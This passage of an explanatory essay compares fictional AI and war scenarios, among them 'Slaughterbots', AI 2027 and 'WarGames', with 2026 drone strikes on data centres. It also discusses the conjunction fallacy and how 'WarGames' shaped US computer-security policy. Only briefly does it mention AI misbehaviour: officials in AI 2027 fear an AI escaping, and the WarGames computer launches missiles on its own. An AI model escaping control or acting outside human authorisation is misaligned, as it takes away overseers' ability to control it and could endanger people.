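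| Iran on Amazon, March 2026 | Iranian commanders | Three data centres | Long-range drones | One morning | Outages in the Gulf | Most customers moved elsewhere; no reopening date by mid-September |
| Ukraine on Russia, October 2026 | Ukrainian commanders | Sites of Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte | Long-range drones | Eleven days | Sites with about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity | Most services back in five weeks; repairs continuing |

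Of the fictional scenarios, the film "Slaughterbots" is closest to real events on cost, because its cheap drones do damage far out of proportion to their price, as drones have in the Gulf and Russia. *AI 2027* resembles real events in two other ways. Its governments retaliate after an attack, as Ukraine did after Russia struck Ukrainian data centres, and its computers are easier to attack because they are concentrated in a few places.

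The differences are larger. People ordered every strike in 2026 and chose the buildings beforehand. The damage was local, and customers could often move their computing to another city, an option nobody has in "The Terminator". The real attacks also took much longer to have their full effect, because Ukraine had to return night after night and Yandex kept some services running between strikes.

Iran, Russia and Ukraine mainly wanted to win wars they were already fighting. In each of the invented stories, AI is either the weapon or the reason for the conflict. None has an army bombing a cloud company to hurt the enemy's shops and banks, although the first large-scale attacks on data centres were of this kind.

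### What a scenario can prove

A scenario can show that a chain of events is possible, if each step could follow from the one before, which helps rebut claims that it could never happen. It can also expose a missing defence, even if the attack it depicts is unlikely. A viewer of "Slaughterbots" may notice that nobody has a plan to protect a crowded lecture hall from small drones. The fictional officials in *AI 2027* set up an emergency shutdown system for data centres because they fear that an AI might escape, and real officials could ask whether they have one.

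You can't tell from a story how probable its events are, because writers choose what happens next and a more likely turn of events may make a duller story. Kokotajlo and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty, and compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go. Inference Magazine's article *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to persuade readers of its authors' beliefs.

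Detail makes this problem worse. Every event in a story has to happen for the whole story to come true, so each added event can only lower its probability. Suppose China has a 50% chance of stealing an American model. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States responds with sabotage, a 70% chance that the sabotage fails, and a 50% chance that both sides then move forces towards Taiwan. Each step in this invented example is at least as likely as not, but the whole chain has only about a 10% chance of happening.

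People tend to judge a scenario more likely when added detail explains how it could happen. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. The second scenario could not be more likely than the first, since every case of it is also a case of the first. But the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

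The chance of a general danger can be much higher than the chance of any one story about it. If twenty different stories each have a 1% chance of coming true and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them comes true is 20%. Showing that *AI 2027* is unlikely in its details therefore doesn't show that a war over AI is unlikely.

Dates and numbers are still worth including because they let readers find out later that a forecast was wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their story because it included them, but "Slaughterbots" can't be graded in the same way because it gives no year.

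### "WarGames" in Washington

President Reagan watched "WarGames" at Camp David in June 1983, the weekend it opened. A few days later he described the plot to advisers and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey looked into it and reported back a week later. "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think," he said, according to Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, *Dark Territory* (2016). In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, that made computer security a national policy and gave the National Security Agency a leading role in it. Congress thought this gave a spy agency too much power over civilian computers, and in 1987 it passed a law that gave a civilian agency responsibility for most of those computers.

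At a congressional hearing in September 1983, members watched a clip from the film and heard from Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old from Milwaukee whose group of friends had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The following year, Congress passed the first federal law against computer hacking.

The evidence that outsiders could get into important computers came from sources other than WarGames. Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND whom the film's writers consulted, had warned in 1967 that computers with many remote users were insecure. His warning had been available to officials for 16 years when Reagan asked whether the film's plot could happen. Vessey's inquiry and the Milwaukee teenagers' break-ins then confirmed the risk. They didn't confirm the other half of the plot, in which a computer launches the missiles by itself, and viewers would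 have been wrong to believe that part because the film was right about hackers.
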